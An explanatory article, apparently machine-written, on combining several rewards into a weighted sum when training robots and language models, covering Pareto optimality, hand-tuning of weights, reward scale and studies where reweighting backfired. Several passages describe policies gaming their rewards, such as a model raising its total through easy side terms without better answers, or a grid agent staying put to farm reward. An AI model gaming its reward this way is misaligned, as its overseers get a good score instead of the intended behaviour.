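# Hand-tuned reward weights, and policies that do well on average but fail a specific preference

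## What a weighted sum of rewards is

A weighted sum of rewards combines a learning system's performance on several goals into a single score. The designer measures performance on each goal with its own reward, multiplies each reward by a fixed number (its weight) and adds the products. Training then adjusts the system to make the total as high as possible. Engineers use such sums to train robots and driving systems, which must balance speed against safety and comfort, and language models, whose answers should be correct, in the right format and of reasonable length.

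### Reinforcement learning with a single reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act and scoring the results. At each step the system observes its situation, called the state, and takes an action. It then receives a number, called the reward, and enters a new state that depends on the old state, the action and usually some chance. A *policy* is the system's rule for choosing actions. The *return* of one run of a policy is the sum of the rewards from that run. For tasks with no natural end, the return usually discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, giving r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ⋯.

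Because every step involves chance, the same policy earns different returns on different runs. The return is therefore a random variable, as Grand-Clément (2026) points out in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. The standard aim of training is to maximize the expected return, which is the average over all the runs the policy could produce, weighted by their probability.

For a language model, the policy is the model itself, the prompt is the state, and in the simplest treatment the whole answer is one action with one reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which the model produces four answers to a mathematics prompt and an automatic checker scores them 1.0, 0.0, 0.5 and 1.0, for an average of 0.625. Training makes the two above-average answers more likely, the half-right answer slightly less likely, and the wrong answer much less likely.

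### Several rewards at once

Most real tasks have more than one objective, meaning one thing the system should do well, measured by its own reward. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2022), in *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning*, take the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant, whose operator cares about power output, water for irrigation and the risk of floods. With K objectives, every run earns K separate totals. That list is the *reward profile* of the run. Averaging each total over all possible runs gives the *return vector* of the policy π:

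v(π) = (v₁(π), v₂(π), …, v_K(π))

A list of numbers does not, in general, settle which of two policies is better. One car may arrive sooner and the other may keep a safer distance. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, argue that an expert who declines to rank two such drives is behaving rationally, since neither drive beats the other on both counts. A training algorithm built for one reward still needs a single number to maximise. Any rule that turns the vector into such a number is a *scalarisation*, and the weighted sum, also known as linear scalarisation, is the most popular:

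J(π) = Σₖ wₖvₖ(π) = w₁v₁(π) + w₂v₂(π) + … + w_K v_K(π)

The weights are non-negative, so something undesirable, such as fuel use, enters as a negative reward. Hayes and colleagues define each weight as the amount that one unit of its objective contributes to the total. Sometimes these amounts are already known. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes a mine that yields several minerals, where the objectives are the kilos of each mineral, the weights are the market prices per kilo, and the sum is the money earned. Objectives such as comfort and speed have no market price, so for most robots and language models somebody has to choose the weights.

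Textbook definitions often require the weights to add up to 1. This is a convention, since multiplying every weight by the same positive number does not change the ranking of policies, and practitioners do not always follow it. *OmniSapiens* (2026), which presents a model for interpreting social behaviour, uses a reward of 0.8 times the task score, 0.2 times a format score, and 0.75 times a length term that penalises overlong answers, added together.

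### A worked example

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026), a paper on training language models with several rewards, defines the correctness reward as 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The format reward is 1 if the response fits a prescribed pattern and 0 otherwise. The length reward is 1 − x², where x is how far the response's length is from a lower threshold to an upper one, as a fraction. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 4,000 tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes). A response of 2,000 tokens is halfway, so x is 0.5 and the length reward is 0.75.

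The table gives the profiles of three invented answers to one question and their weighted sums under two invented sets of weights. The weights appear in the order correctness, length, format.

| Answer | Correctness | Length | Format | Sum with 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Sum with 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2,000 tokens, right format | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.925 | 0.900 |
| Correct, 3,200 tokens, wrong format | 1 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.608 | 0.544 |
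| Incorrect, 400 tokens, right format | 0 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.497 | 0.596 |

With the first set of weights, the rambling correct answer scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.608, and the short incorrect one scores 0.497. Moving a tenth of the weight from correctness to length reverses their order by raising the incorrect answer's score to 0.596. Someone who sees only that score cannot tell that the answer was wrong.

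These sums score single answers, whereas J describes a policy. Averaging each reward over all runs and then applying the weights gives the same result as weighting every reward as it arrives and averaging the totals. Roijers and colleagues and Grand-Clément both derive this from the linearity of expectation. A designer can therefore add up the weighted rewards beforehand and give the sum to an ordinary single-reward algorithm, which *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists among the method's advantages.

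A weighted sum gives the same result whether it is applied to the total rewards or to each step's rewards and then added up. Other scalarisations lack this property. Roijers and colleagues consider a two-step run that earns (0, 3) and then (3, 0), scored by its shortfall from an ideal of (3, 3). The totals are (3, 3), so scoring them gives 0. Scoring each step and adding the results gives −3.03. A weighted sum with equal weights of 0.5 gives 3 either way.

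### Pareto dominance and the guarantee for positive weights

Some return vectors can be compared without weights. A policy *Pareto-dominates* another if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy dominates it, and the return vectors of all such policies form the *Pareto front*. Moving along the front to improve one objective makes at least one other objective worse.

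Grand-Clément gives a two-objective example in which four policies have the return vectors (0, 4), (½, 4), (1, 2) and (1, 0). The vector (½, 4) dominates (0, 4), and (1, 2) dominates (1, 0). Neither (½, 4) nor (1, 2) dominates the other, so both lie on the Pareto front, along with the mixtures obtained by choosing between their policies at random.

By a classical result, a policy that maximises J is Pareto optimal if every weight is strictly positive. If another policy dominated it, with every return at least as high and at least one higher, that policy would have a higher J because all the weights are positive. This would contradict the assumption that the first policy maximises J.

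The proof requires every weight to be strictly positive. Cordone's *Decision Methods and Models*, a lecture course at the University of Milan, shows that when a weight is zero, an improvement on that objective adds nothing to the sum, so a dominated solution can tie for the highest score. In Grand-Clément's example, weights of 0 and 1 give both (0, 4) and (½, 4) a score of 4, although the second is better.

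A very small weight causes a milder version of the same problem, because training rarely finds the exact maximum. If a policy's J is within ε of the best possible, another policy could still improve objective k by as much as ε/wₖ without doing worse on any other objective. This limit is loosest for the objective with the smallest weight. With a shortfall of 0.1 and a weight of 0.01, for example, the policy could score as much as 10 units lower on that objective than it needs to, with no gain on the others.

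### What the guarantee leaves open

Pareto optimality only rules out policies that could do better on one reward without doing worse on another. For example, the fastest possible driving policy is Pareto optimal however dangerous it is, as long as no equally fast policy is safer.

The guarantee also does not determine which point on the front training will reach. In Grand-Clément's example, if the two weights add up to 1, the maximiser is (½, 4) when the weight on the first objective is below 0.8, and (1, 2) when it is above. Both points satisfy the theorem, so it does not help a designer who would accept only one of them. There can also be points on the front that no choice of weights will produce, which a later section discusses.

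The weighted sum also leaves open how the policy behaves in any particular scenario, meaning a describable kind of situation or prompt. Each entry of the return vector is an expectation over runs, so it averages over the situations in which runs begin, in proportion to how often each occurs. Suppose the safety reward is 1 for a safe run and 0 for an unsafe one, and a policy is safe everywhere except in a scenario that makes up 1% of runs, where it always fails. Its expected safety reward is 0.99. If safety has a weight of 0.3, the failure lowers J by 0.003, and a slight gain in speed across the other 99% of runs can more than offset it. The resulting policy may well be Pareto optimal.

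### The weights, the rewards and what the designer wants

The weights are only one possible cause of a trained policy's disappointing behavior, so it helps to distinguish them from the rewards they multiply and from what the designer actually wants.

The effect of a weight depends on the scale of its reward. If an engineer measures a robot's speed in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second, the speed reward becomes 3.6 times as large, which has the same effect on training as multiplying its weight by 3.6. *OmniSapiens* gives length a weight of 0.75 and the task a weight of 0.8, but these weights alone do not show that length matters nearly as much as the task.

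Each reward is a formula that stands in for something harder to measure, and changing the weights does not fix a formula that measures the wrong thing. *OmniSapiens* scores free-text answers by cosine similarity, a numerical measure of how close they are to a reference answer. Closeness is related to correctness but is not the same thing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists similar problems with the usual parts of a reasoning reward: a reward for good intermediate steps may also reward plausible but false ones, and a length penalty may discourage reasoning that the problem needs.

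What the designer wants exists before either of these, often only as a loose idea. The designer may not even be the right person to decide it. Hayes and colleagues object that an engineer who writes a single reward function is making assumptions about the preferences of the people responsible for the decision (a government, in the case of the reservoir) while also guessing how the numbers will change behaviour. They describe a traffic-control system with one objective for pollution across part of a city. A map of the results then shows high pollution around a school. The wish to keep pollution low there existed from the start, but no reward expressed it. A heavier weight on overall pollution might not help the school, since the system could lower pollution on other streets instead. Their remedy is to split the objective in two, with a separate reward for sensitive places.

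A weighted sum also does not express a *critical preference*, which must hold in every scenario where it applies, whatever the system gains elsewhere. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one objective makes up for a loss on another. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training language models, gives an example with five terms: correctness, a bonus for grounding the answer in evidence, and penalties for cost, redundancy and faulty actions. Correctness has a weight of 1.00, but the other terms count whether or not the answer is correct and are often easier to score well on, so a model can improve its total without improving its answers.

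A policy can have a high J and still break a critical preference. For example, a delivery robot might be quick and smooth on nearly every trip but pass too close to people in a crowded corridor.

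## Why practitioners set the weights by hand

Most designers find their weights by trial and error. They write the reward terms, guess a weight for each, train a policy and watch how it behaves. If the behaviour isn't acceptable, they change a weight or rewrite a term and train again.

Hayes and colleagues describe this loop for the reservoir. The engineer starts with a large penalty for a flood, a reward for the power produced at each step, and a penalty for each step in which farmers get too little water. If the trained policy leaves the farmers short, the engineer might double the irrigation penalty and start over.

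Because the reward keeps changing, the designer cannot use its total to tell whether one round improved on the last, and needs another way to compare them. According to Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, this may be an explicit performance measure or only the designer's own judgement.

A practitioner can change a weight in seconds but must run training again to see the effect. Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025), who simulate human arm movements, report in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* that each run takes 12 to 72 hours on a modern workstation. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) report in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* that a run for a car-racing agent takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles.

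### How common the practice is

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely, mostly by writing to their authors. For eight papers, the authors described how they had arrived at their rewards, and all had written a weighted sum and then adjusted the weights or terms by hand until the policy satisfied them. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 experts in reinforcement learning, 92% of whom had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. Both samples are small, and the driving figure covers only the authors who replied, but both suggest that designing rewards by trial and error is common.

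Many researchers never tune reward weights themselves. Roy (2024) points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most research uses established benchmarks with ready-made rewards, and that the choice of reward becomes a major factor only when someone builds a real application.

Published papers also tend to leave out the trial and error. Selder and colleagues note that researchers rarely report the reward functions that failed along the way, and Hayes and colleagues complain that papers rarely report the computing time spent on them. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, only one fully described its reward, discount factor, time step length and the conditions that end a run.

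Some recent papers do print their weights. The social-behaviour model described earlier is an example from language models. Selder and colleagues give another for a simulated arm that must press whichever of four coloured buttons matches a display:

reward = 8 × bonus − 1 × distance − 1 × effort

The bonus is 1 when the arm presses the correct button and 0 otherwise. The distance term grows with the gap between fingertip and button, and the effort term grows with the work the muscles do. For a typing task the same team raised the bonus weight to 30, and for steering a toy car by joystick they lowered it to 1. The weights differ mainly because of how often the bonus can be collected, rather than how much success matters in each task. In typing, the run ends after one bonus, whereas the car can collect the bonus at every time step it stays in the target area, so fifty steps there add up to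 50, more than the 30 from typing.

Rewards for harder tasks have more terms. GT Sophy, an agent from Sony AI, beat top human players of the racing game Gran Turismo. In the version that Ma and colleagues describe, its reward has eight terms: progress along the track, leaving the course, hitting a wall, at-fault collisions, collisions of any kind, overtaking, large steering changes and frequent steering changes. Ma and colleagues don't give the weights.

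### The practical case for hand-set weights

The most obvious advantage of a weighted sum is that it works with ordinary single-reward algorithms. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, who work on multi-objective reinforcement learning and criticise the use of weighted sums, concede that methods which keep the rewards separate generally need more computation, and that the gap widens as the number of objectives grows. These methods are also newer and less thoroughly optimised. The three researchers estimate that multi-objective work makes up less than 1% of research in reinforcement learning.

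Limits are awkward to express in a single reward. Vamplew and colleagues consider a designer who wants to maximise one objective while reaching a threshold on another. The designer cannot reward this step by step, because the total on the second objective may pass the threshold and later fall below it. The learner therefore has to receive zero at every step until the end of the run, when the result is known. Booth and colleagues observe that such sparse rewards can be hard to learn from, which is why practitioners usually replace them with rewards that give feedback throughout the run.

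The best evidence that rough weights can suffice comes from Selder and colleagues, who trained more than 500 policies while varying the reward terms and their weights. In the button task without an effort term, policies succeeded 100% of the time at every bonus weight they tried from 0.5 to 100. Large bonuses only slowed learning, which took 12 million training steps at a weight of 8 and 24 million at a weight of 100. Distance weights from 0.1 to 10 also had little effect on success, although low ones sometimes made the arm slower. The team concludes that designers do not need one precise set of weights.

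That conclusion depends on which terms are in the sum. Moving the finger towards a button and pressing it are parts of the same behaviour, so the distance and bonus terms hardly conflict. The effort term does conflict with them, because staying still takes the least effort, and its weight mattered much more. Success began to fall at effort weights of about 2 or higher, depending on the measure of effort. Under three of the four measures, weights above 10 made the arm either fail altogether or press only the button nearest its starting position. A bonus weight of 8 also worsened performance in a task that required the arm to follow a moving target and gave the bonus at every step. The finding is therefore reassuring for rewards whose terms support one another, but is weaker evidence about trade-offs such as speed against safety.

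Trial and error can also help designers learn what they want. Knox and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of it, accept two uses. A designer may tune a *shaping reward*, an extra reward used only to guide learning, because it is part of the solution and doesn't change the definition of the task. A designer may also watch a trained policy, realise that the original idea of good performance was wrong, and change the reward accordingly. They object to changing the definition of the task merely because a particular algorithm then does better on it.

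Setting the weights by hand may not save computation. Hayes and colleagues argue that a fair comparison has to include all the training runs in the tuning loop, and that a method that produces many policies at once may use less computation overall because it can share work among them. Which approach uses less in a given project depends on how many rounds of hand-tuning would have been needed, and papers seldom report that number.

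Stopping at the first acceptable policy can also mean missing a better one. Hayes and colleagues compare two studies of a wet clutch, a mechanical part that should engage quickly and smoothly. The earlier study used a single reward and got acceptable results. The later one examined policies trained under several combinations of the two aims and found some that were better than the originals. The engineers in the first study could not have known this because they had seen only a few of the possible combinations.

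A single total also makes mistakes harder to diagnose. Hayes and colleagues imagine asking why a robot broke a vase instead of swerving. An agent that has learned only the total can report that swerving would have lowered the total by 3.451. An agent that tracks separate objectives might report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5%. The owner could then judge whether the robot had overestimated the risk to the dog or given that risk too much weight.

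### What happens when experts tune a reward

Booth and colleagues tested the loop in Hungry Thirsty, a small simulated world where an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, in which it is not hungry.

The designer sets a reward for each of four states, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. These rewards do not correspond exactly to weights on separate objectives, but the designer's problem is similar. The designer has to choose a few numbers that produce the right behaviour once the algorithm has added them up over a whole run.

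The team trained agents with 5,196 different reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did on the true measure over the whole of training. They then repeated this with a different setting of the learning algorithm. The two rankings barely agreed, so a reward function that worked well under one setting would not necessarily work well under another. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.04 and 0.12. With one reward function, the average total of well-fed steps was somewhere between 5,000 and 20,000 under one discount factor and between 87,000 and 102,000 under another. When the team compared four learning algorithms using 107 reward functions, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

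Booth and colleagues use *overfitting* to describe a reward that works well with the algorithm and settings the designer used while tuning it, but poorly with others. This matters for the ordinary tuning loop because designers often change those settings later. For example, Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final policy for longer than the trial versions.

In the second part of the study, 30 people each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for a top-ten result. All had studied reinforcement learning or used it in research. Most were PhD students, and the rest were master's students, advanced undergraduates and one postdoctoral researcher. On average they tried 4.1 different reward functions.

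The team then looked at the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layout. Fifteen of them (68%) had overfitted, meaning that a reward they had tried and abandoned clearly beat their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with one of these algorithms and submitted another that scored 1,031. The criterion is fairly easy to meet, since a single algorithm is enough and the required gap was 20,000 well-fed steps out of a possible million. Even so, the result shows that participants often didn't submit their most dependable reward.

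The other result is more relevant to failures in particular scenarios. For each submitted reward, the researchers computed the best possible behaviour and checked whether it matched the best behaviour for the real task. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53%) had written a reward that was wrong in at least one layout.

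One of these rewards gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of these, and 1 for being neither. In the smaller of the study's two grids, the food is three steps from the water in the easiest layout and nine in the hardest. An agent can walk three steps without becoming thirsty about 73% of the time, but nine steps only about 39% of the time. The walk was worth the risk when the food was close, but when it was far away, the agent could earn more by staying at the water, hungry, and collecting 0.5 at every step. A designer who had watched the agent only in the easiest layout would have missed this problem.

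The participants' comments help to explain the mistakes. Most participants (83%) chose numbers by judging how good each state was compared with the others. Only 30% mentioned that the algorithm adds up rewards, which makes a small positive reward attractive if the agent can collect it indefinitely. Almost all participants (97%) also used a more elaborate reward than necessary, since every available algorithm could learn from a reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise.

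The study shows that people trained in the field often get four numbers wrong in a very small environment. It covers only one simple task and a single hour of work, and it has no comparison group that designed rewards another way, so it cannot show that trial and error is worse than the alternatives.

### Whether one number is enough in principle

Some researchers defend the single reward on more general grounds. Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that any goal can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further in *Reward is Enough*, arguing that reward maximisation can account for intelligence and the abilities that go with it. In their example, an agent earns +1 for each round pebble it collects. To do this well, it may have to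 learn to recognise pebbles, understand tides, use tools and persuade people to help.

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, who wrote the reply *Scalar Reward is Not Enough* with collaborators, summarised its argument for readers interested in AI safety. They find the pebble collector alarming because its reward doesn't penalise any harm it might do while collecting. They argue that a trustworthy agent would need further objectives, such as safety, obedience to the law and respect for social norms, and a way to handle conflicts between them.

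In passages that Vamplew and colleagues quote, Silver and colleagues accept that a problem may have several objectives and that special formulations may suit particular applications. They argue, however, that one reward can represent a weighted combination of the objectives, and that a solution to the general problem will also solve the special cases. Vamplew and colleagues agree that a single reward can represent such a combination, but they consider the multi-objective problem the general one, because a single reward is the case with one objective. Vamplew and colleagues also recall Sutton saying in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

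Their main objections concern what a weighted combination leaves out:

- In some environments no set of weights leads to certain policies, and one of those may be the best compromise.
- Even when suitable weights exist, they can be hard to find, because the results may respond to the weights in a very uneven way. In the authors' own work on avoiding side effects, some problems took much more time and effort to tune for a safe policy with a single reward than with several.
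- When people's preferences change, an agent trained on one total has to learn a new policy.

The method they recommend also reduces the objectives to a single number. The agent receives the separate rewards, learns what each action leads to on every objective, and only then applies a function that describes what the user wants. The two camps therefore disagree more about when to combine the objectives than about whether to combine them.

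The reward hypothesis also gives less support to hand-tuned weights than it may appear to. Even if a suitable reward exists for any goal, it may not be a weighted sum of the terms an engineer happened to write, and the engineer may not find the right weights by trying a few. The objection about unreachable policies applies to weighted sums, not to other single-number rewards. A non-linear formula might reach those policies, although Vamplew and colleagues point out that it may bring back the problem of rewards that arrive only at the end. Their point about changing preferences applies more broadly, to any reward that the designer combines before training.

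### Attempts to help or replace the tuner

Selder and colleagues recommend starting with a term that guides the policy towards the goal and adding a bonus for completing the task. The tuner then adjusts the bonus according to whether the policy can collect it once or repeatedly, and adds an effort penalty only if the movements are unstable. With a guiding term and a bonus of 30, their typing agent got at most 10% of characters wrong after 2 million training steps. An earlier approach needed 5 million steps and two-stage training to get below 10%.

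Another way to help practitioners is to give them feedback before any training. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander, a standard test problem in which a craft must land between two flags. All held a master's degree or a doctorate and used reinforcement learning in their work. Equal weights do not work in Lunar Lander because the eight reward terms need weights of very different sizes.

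Each participant watched 15 pairs of video clips in which an expert had marked the better flight. Whenever they changed the weights, the screen showed the total reward for both flights in each pair, so they could see whether their weights favoured the same flight as the expert. Six of the 11 also saw the trajectory alignment coefficient, a score for how well the preferences implied by their weights agreed with the expert's overall. The researchers trained agents only after the tuning was finished, and tested each participant's final reward in 125 landings.

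Agents trained on the rewards of the group with the score reached the landing pad 63% of the time on average, against 20% for the other five participants. Muslimani and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant, but the groups were very small and the standard errors were large (18 and 20 percentage points). With five participants, an average of 20% and a standard error of 20 points imply that one person's reward worked almost every time. The other four spent a session tuning weights with the totals in front of them, and agents trained on their rewards almost never reached the pad.

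Participants reported about 30% less workload with the score, but they still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it. So Muslimani and colleagues also developed a way to learn the reward directly from the expert's choices. In Lunar Lander and two other standard tasks, it did at least as well as the usual method of learning from preferences. Both methods are automatic, so the comparison does not show how much either would improve on a careful human tuner.

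Ma and colleagues tried to have language models do most of the reward design. Their system started from one sentence, which asked for an agent to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". A language model wrote the reward in code as a weighted sum of terms and chose the weights. In each round, the system produced ten such rewards, discarded half and trained an agent on each of the other five. A model that can interpret video picked the best agent, and one of the researchers described that agent's faults in writing. The language model then revised the reward, for example by changing a weight or adding a term. After four rounds, the system trained a final agent for the full training time.

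This is still trial and error, but a model does it instead of an engineer. It also uses a lot of computation. The 20 shorter training runs in one search add up to four full-length runs, not counting the training of the final agent.

The team repeated the search ten times and raced the final agents from last place against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. An agent that spent too long off the track or in contact with other cars was counted as finishing last. The limits came from the worst results among five GT Sophy agents. All ten final agents stayed within them, and three finished in better positions on average than GT Sophy, which used a reward that experts had refined over a long period. When a language model wrote the comments instead of the researcher, only three of ten agents stayed within the limits.

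Ma and colleagues also tested whether better weights alone could fix a poor reward. They used the reward from their most successful search as a reference and took poor rewards from two searches that had gone badly. They kept the terms of each poor reward and automatically adjusted the weights until its totals matched the reference's as closely as possible on a sample of recorded driving. The match was almost perfect in both cases, and they then trained new agents.

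One of the two agents improved. The other finished in better positions than before but collided with other cars more often, and it did worse than the researchers had expected from the reference reward. This is probably because the recorded races contained little of the driving that the new agent learned, so two totals that agreed on the recordings could still differ on that driving. Two cases are too few to say how often such shortfalls happen.

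## How weights turn into behaviour, and where they mislead

In training, reward weights only multiply the rewards. The trained policy's behaviour also depends on the units of each reward, which policies the task allows, and how close the training algorithm comes to the best of them. Weights of 0.6 for safety and 0.4 for speed therefore don't guarantee that safety will matter one and a half times as much as speed in the resulting behaviour, though a designer may read them that way.

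### The scale of a reward

As the first section showed, changing the units of a reward has the same effect as changing its weight. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, showed how large this effect can be in a task small enough to solve exactly. An agent chooses once between going left, up or right, and receives two rewards. Going left, for example, earns 1 on the first objective and 4 on the second. With equal weights, the trained policy went up. It went right with a weight of 0.9 on the first objective, and left with 0.9 on the second.

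The researchers then multiplied every reward for the first objective by 20 and left the weights unchanged. The policy now went right under equal weights. It also went right with a weight of 0.9 on the second objective, so it did what was best for the first objective even though the designer had stated a nine-to-one preference for the second.

If going right earns rewards of 4 and 1, and going left earns 1 and 4, then with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, left scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.7 and right scores 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3. If the first reward is multiplied by 20, left scores 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6 and right scores 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 1 = 8.9. This is the same as raising the first weight from 0.1 to 2. In the original units, the weights are therefore 2 and 0.9, or about 0.69 and 0.31 if they have to add up to 1.

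A reward's influence on the choice between policies depends on how much it varies between them, not on how large it is. If one policy earns a reward of 100 and another earns 101, the difference is only 1. An objective's *effective weight* is its weight multiplied by the range of returns that the available policies earn on it. Suppose the available policies all get the format right in 98% to 100% of answers, while their correctness ranges from 40% to 80%. A format weight of 0.5 can then change the total by at most 0.01, while a correctness weight of 0.2 can change it by up to 0.08.

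The designer rarely knows these ranges in advance. Abdolmaleki and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose rewards might be measured in square feet cleaned, kilowatt-hours used and motor effort. Knowing that cleaning matters most does little to narrow down the weights, because the designer also has to know how large each reward tends to be. The same problem appeared when the team trained a simulated humanoid to run fast while keeping its movements economical. After they made the penalty for large actions ten times bigger, none of their weighted-sum policies earned a high reward for running.

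Their own method replaces the weights with limits on how far each objective may shift the policy's action probabilities in one update. Probabilities have no units, so the method led to the same three choices before and after the multiplication by 20. They also tried it on a real robot arm that had to push a peg into a hole without straining its wrist. The one policy they trained this way matched the better of two weighted-sum policies on each objective. The designer still has to choose the limits, though, and the team had to train many times with different limits to cover a range of trade-offs.

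A simpler remedy is to divide each reward by its typical range before weighting it. Some algorithms for language models rescale rewards automatically within each training batch. A later section describes the side effects of this.

### Why doubling a weight does not double the result

Even when rewards are on the same scale, behaviour need not change in proportion to their weights. Hayes and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to double the average output of a power-production system. Doubling the reward for power may not achieve this, because outcomes can vary non-linearly with the weights.

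An invented example shows the reason. Suppose a reservoir's results for power and irrigation each run from 0 to 1, and the best trade-offs lie on a quarter circle, so the squares of the two results add up to 1. The policy with the highest weighted sum then has results in the same proportion as the weights.

| Weights, power to irrigation | Power | Irrigation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
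| 2 : 1 | 0.894 | 0.447 |
| 4 : 1 | 0.970 | 0.243 |
| 8 : 1 | 0.992 | 0.124 |

The first doubling of the weight raises power by 26% and cuts irrigation by 37%. The third raises power by only 2% but still cuts irrigation by about half. A designer who looks only at the power figure would conclude that the weight no longer has any effect, while the farmers are losing most of their water.

Weights set an exchange rate between objectives. If power has a weight of 2 and irrigation a weight of 1, giving up irrigation for power is worthwhile as long as one more unit of power means losing less than two units of irrigation. The total irrigation given up depends on the shape of the Pareto front, which the designer usually doesn't know.

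When a weight changes, the direction of the effect on its objective's return is more predictable than the size, at least in theory. If training finds the exact maximum, raising one weight and leaving the others alone cannot lower the return on that objective. Suppose policy A is best under the old weights, and policy B is best after the weight on objective k rises by d. A scores at least as high as B under the old weights, and B scores at least as high as A under the new ones. The new weights add d times each policy's return on k to its old score, so B's return on k must be at least as high as A's.

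### A heavier weight that lowered its own score

Training a large model rarely finds the exact maximum of the weighted reward, and when it doesn't, changing a weight can even shift behaviour in the wrong direction. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained two language models to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams in a standard flow-chart notation. Automatic checks gave each diagram three scores from 0 to 1. The syntax score measures how well the diagram follows the rules of the notation. The readability score (called pragmatic quality in the paper) is higher for small, simple diagrams. The faithfulness score (semantic quality) measures similarity to a reference diagram for the same description. A valid diagram earned a weighted sum of the three scores, and an invalid output earned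 −1.

The researchers compared equal weights with three versions that gave one score 60% of the weight and the other two 20% each. In the main comparison, both models had first learned by imitation from 1,552 example diagrams. The test used 105 other descriptions, with one diagram for each. The table shows the average score on the emphasised quality for valid diagrams only.

| Quality given 60% of the weight | Llama 3.1 8B, equal weights | Llama 3.1 8B, with emphasis | Qwen 2.5 14B, equal weights | Qwen 2.5 14B, with emphasis |
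|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.926 | 0.662 | 0.888 | 0.881 |
| Readability | 0.934 | 0.813 | 0.923 | 0.946 |
| Faithfulness | 0.594 | 0.564 | 0.567 | 0.548 |

For Llama, the smaller model, every emphasis lowered the score it should have raised. The syntax score fell by far the most, and the number of valid diagrams fell with it, from 102 to 82. The syntax scores clustered tightly around the low average regardless of the description, a pattern Rombach and colleagues call policy collapse.

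The reported averages show that this was a failure of training rather than a trade-off, because the Llama model trained with equal weights would score much higher on the 60/20/20 reward than the one trained on it. Counting each invalid output as −1, the equal-weights model would average about 0.81 per description, compared with about 0.32 for the other.

Rombach and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the algorithm produces four diagrams for each description and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Syntax carries 60% of the weight, so the ranking depends mainly on it. If the four diagrams hardly differ in syntax, the signal is mostly noise and the model drifts. The second is that all three scores describe the same diagram, so optimising hard for one can damage the structure they all depend on.

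The researchers tested neither explanation, and the first is not fully convincing. If four diagrams barely differ in syntax, syntax has little effect on their ranking within the group, and the other two scores should largely decide it, even at 20% each.

Other results from the study also make it harder to attribute the collapse to the weights alone. When the team skipped the imitation stage and trained Llama directly with equal weights, its syntax score was 0.664, almost the same as in the collapse. Emphasising syntax, again without the imitation stage, gave a higher score of 0.769, although only 26 outputs were valid. The team also ran the equal-weight reward through two separately written programs that compute the same number, and Llama's syntax scores were 0.926 and 0.869. A difference of nearly 0.06 can therefore arise without any change to the reward. The collapse is much larger than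 that, but some of the smaller differences in the table are not much larger.

Emphasising syntax made no measurable difference to Qwen's syntax score. Emphasising readability raised readability as intended, but the syntax score fell from 0.888 to 0.812. Emphasising faithfulness slightly lowered faithfulness and raised readability to 0.962. The researchers suggest that readability is the easiest score to improve because a model can always draw a simpler diagram, whichever quality has the extra weight.

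Changing the penalty for invalid output from −1 to 0 had a similar effect. Qwen produced almost the same simple structure for every description, with a syntax score of 0.750 and a readability score of 0.964. Rombach and colleagues think the penalty had kept the diagrams varied, because different processes need different structures to be valid. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the number of valid diagrams, which was 104 without the penalty and 101 with it.

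The team recommends equal weights as the default. Their evidence comes mostly from models that had already learned from examples, and from a single uneven ratio, 3:1:1. The evidence also depends on all three scores running from 0 to 1, so it does not apply to tasks such as Lunar Lander.

### Long stretches without change, then a jump

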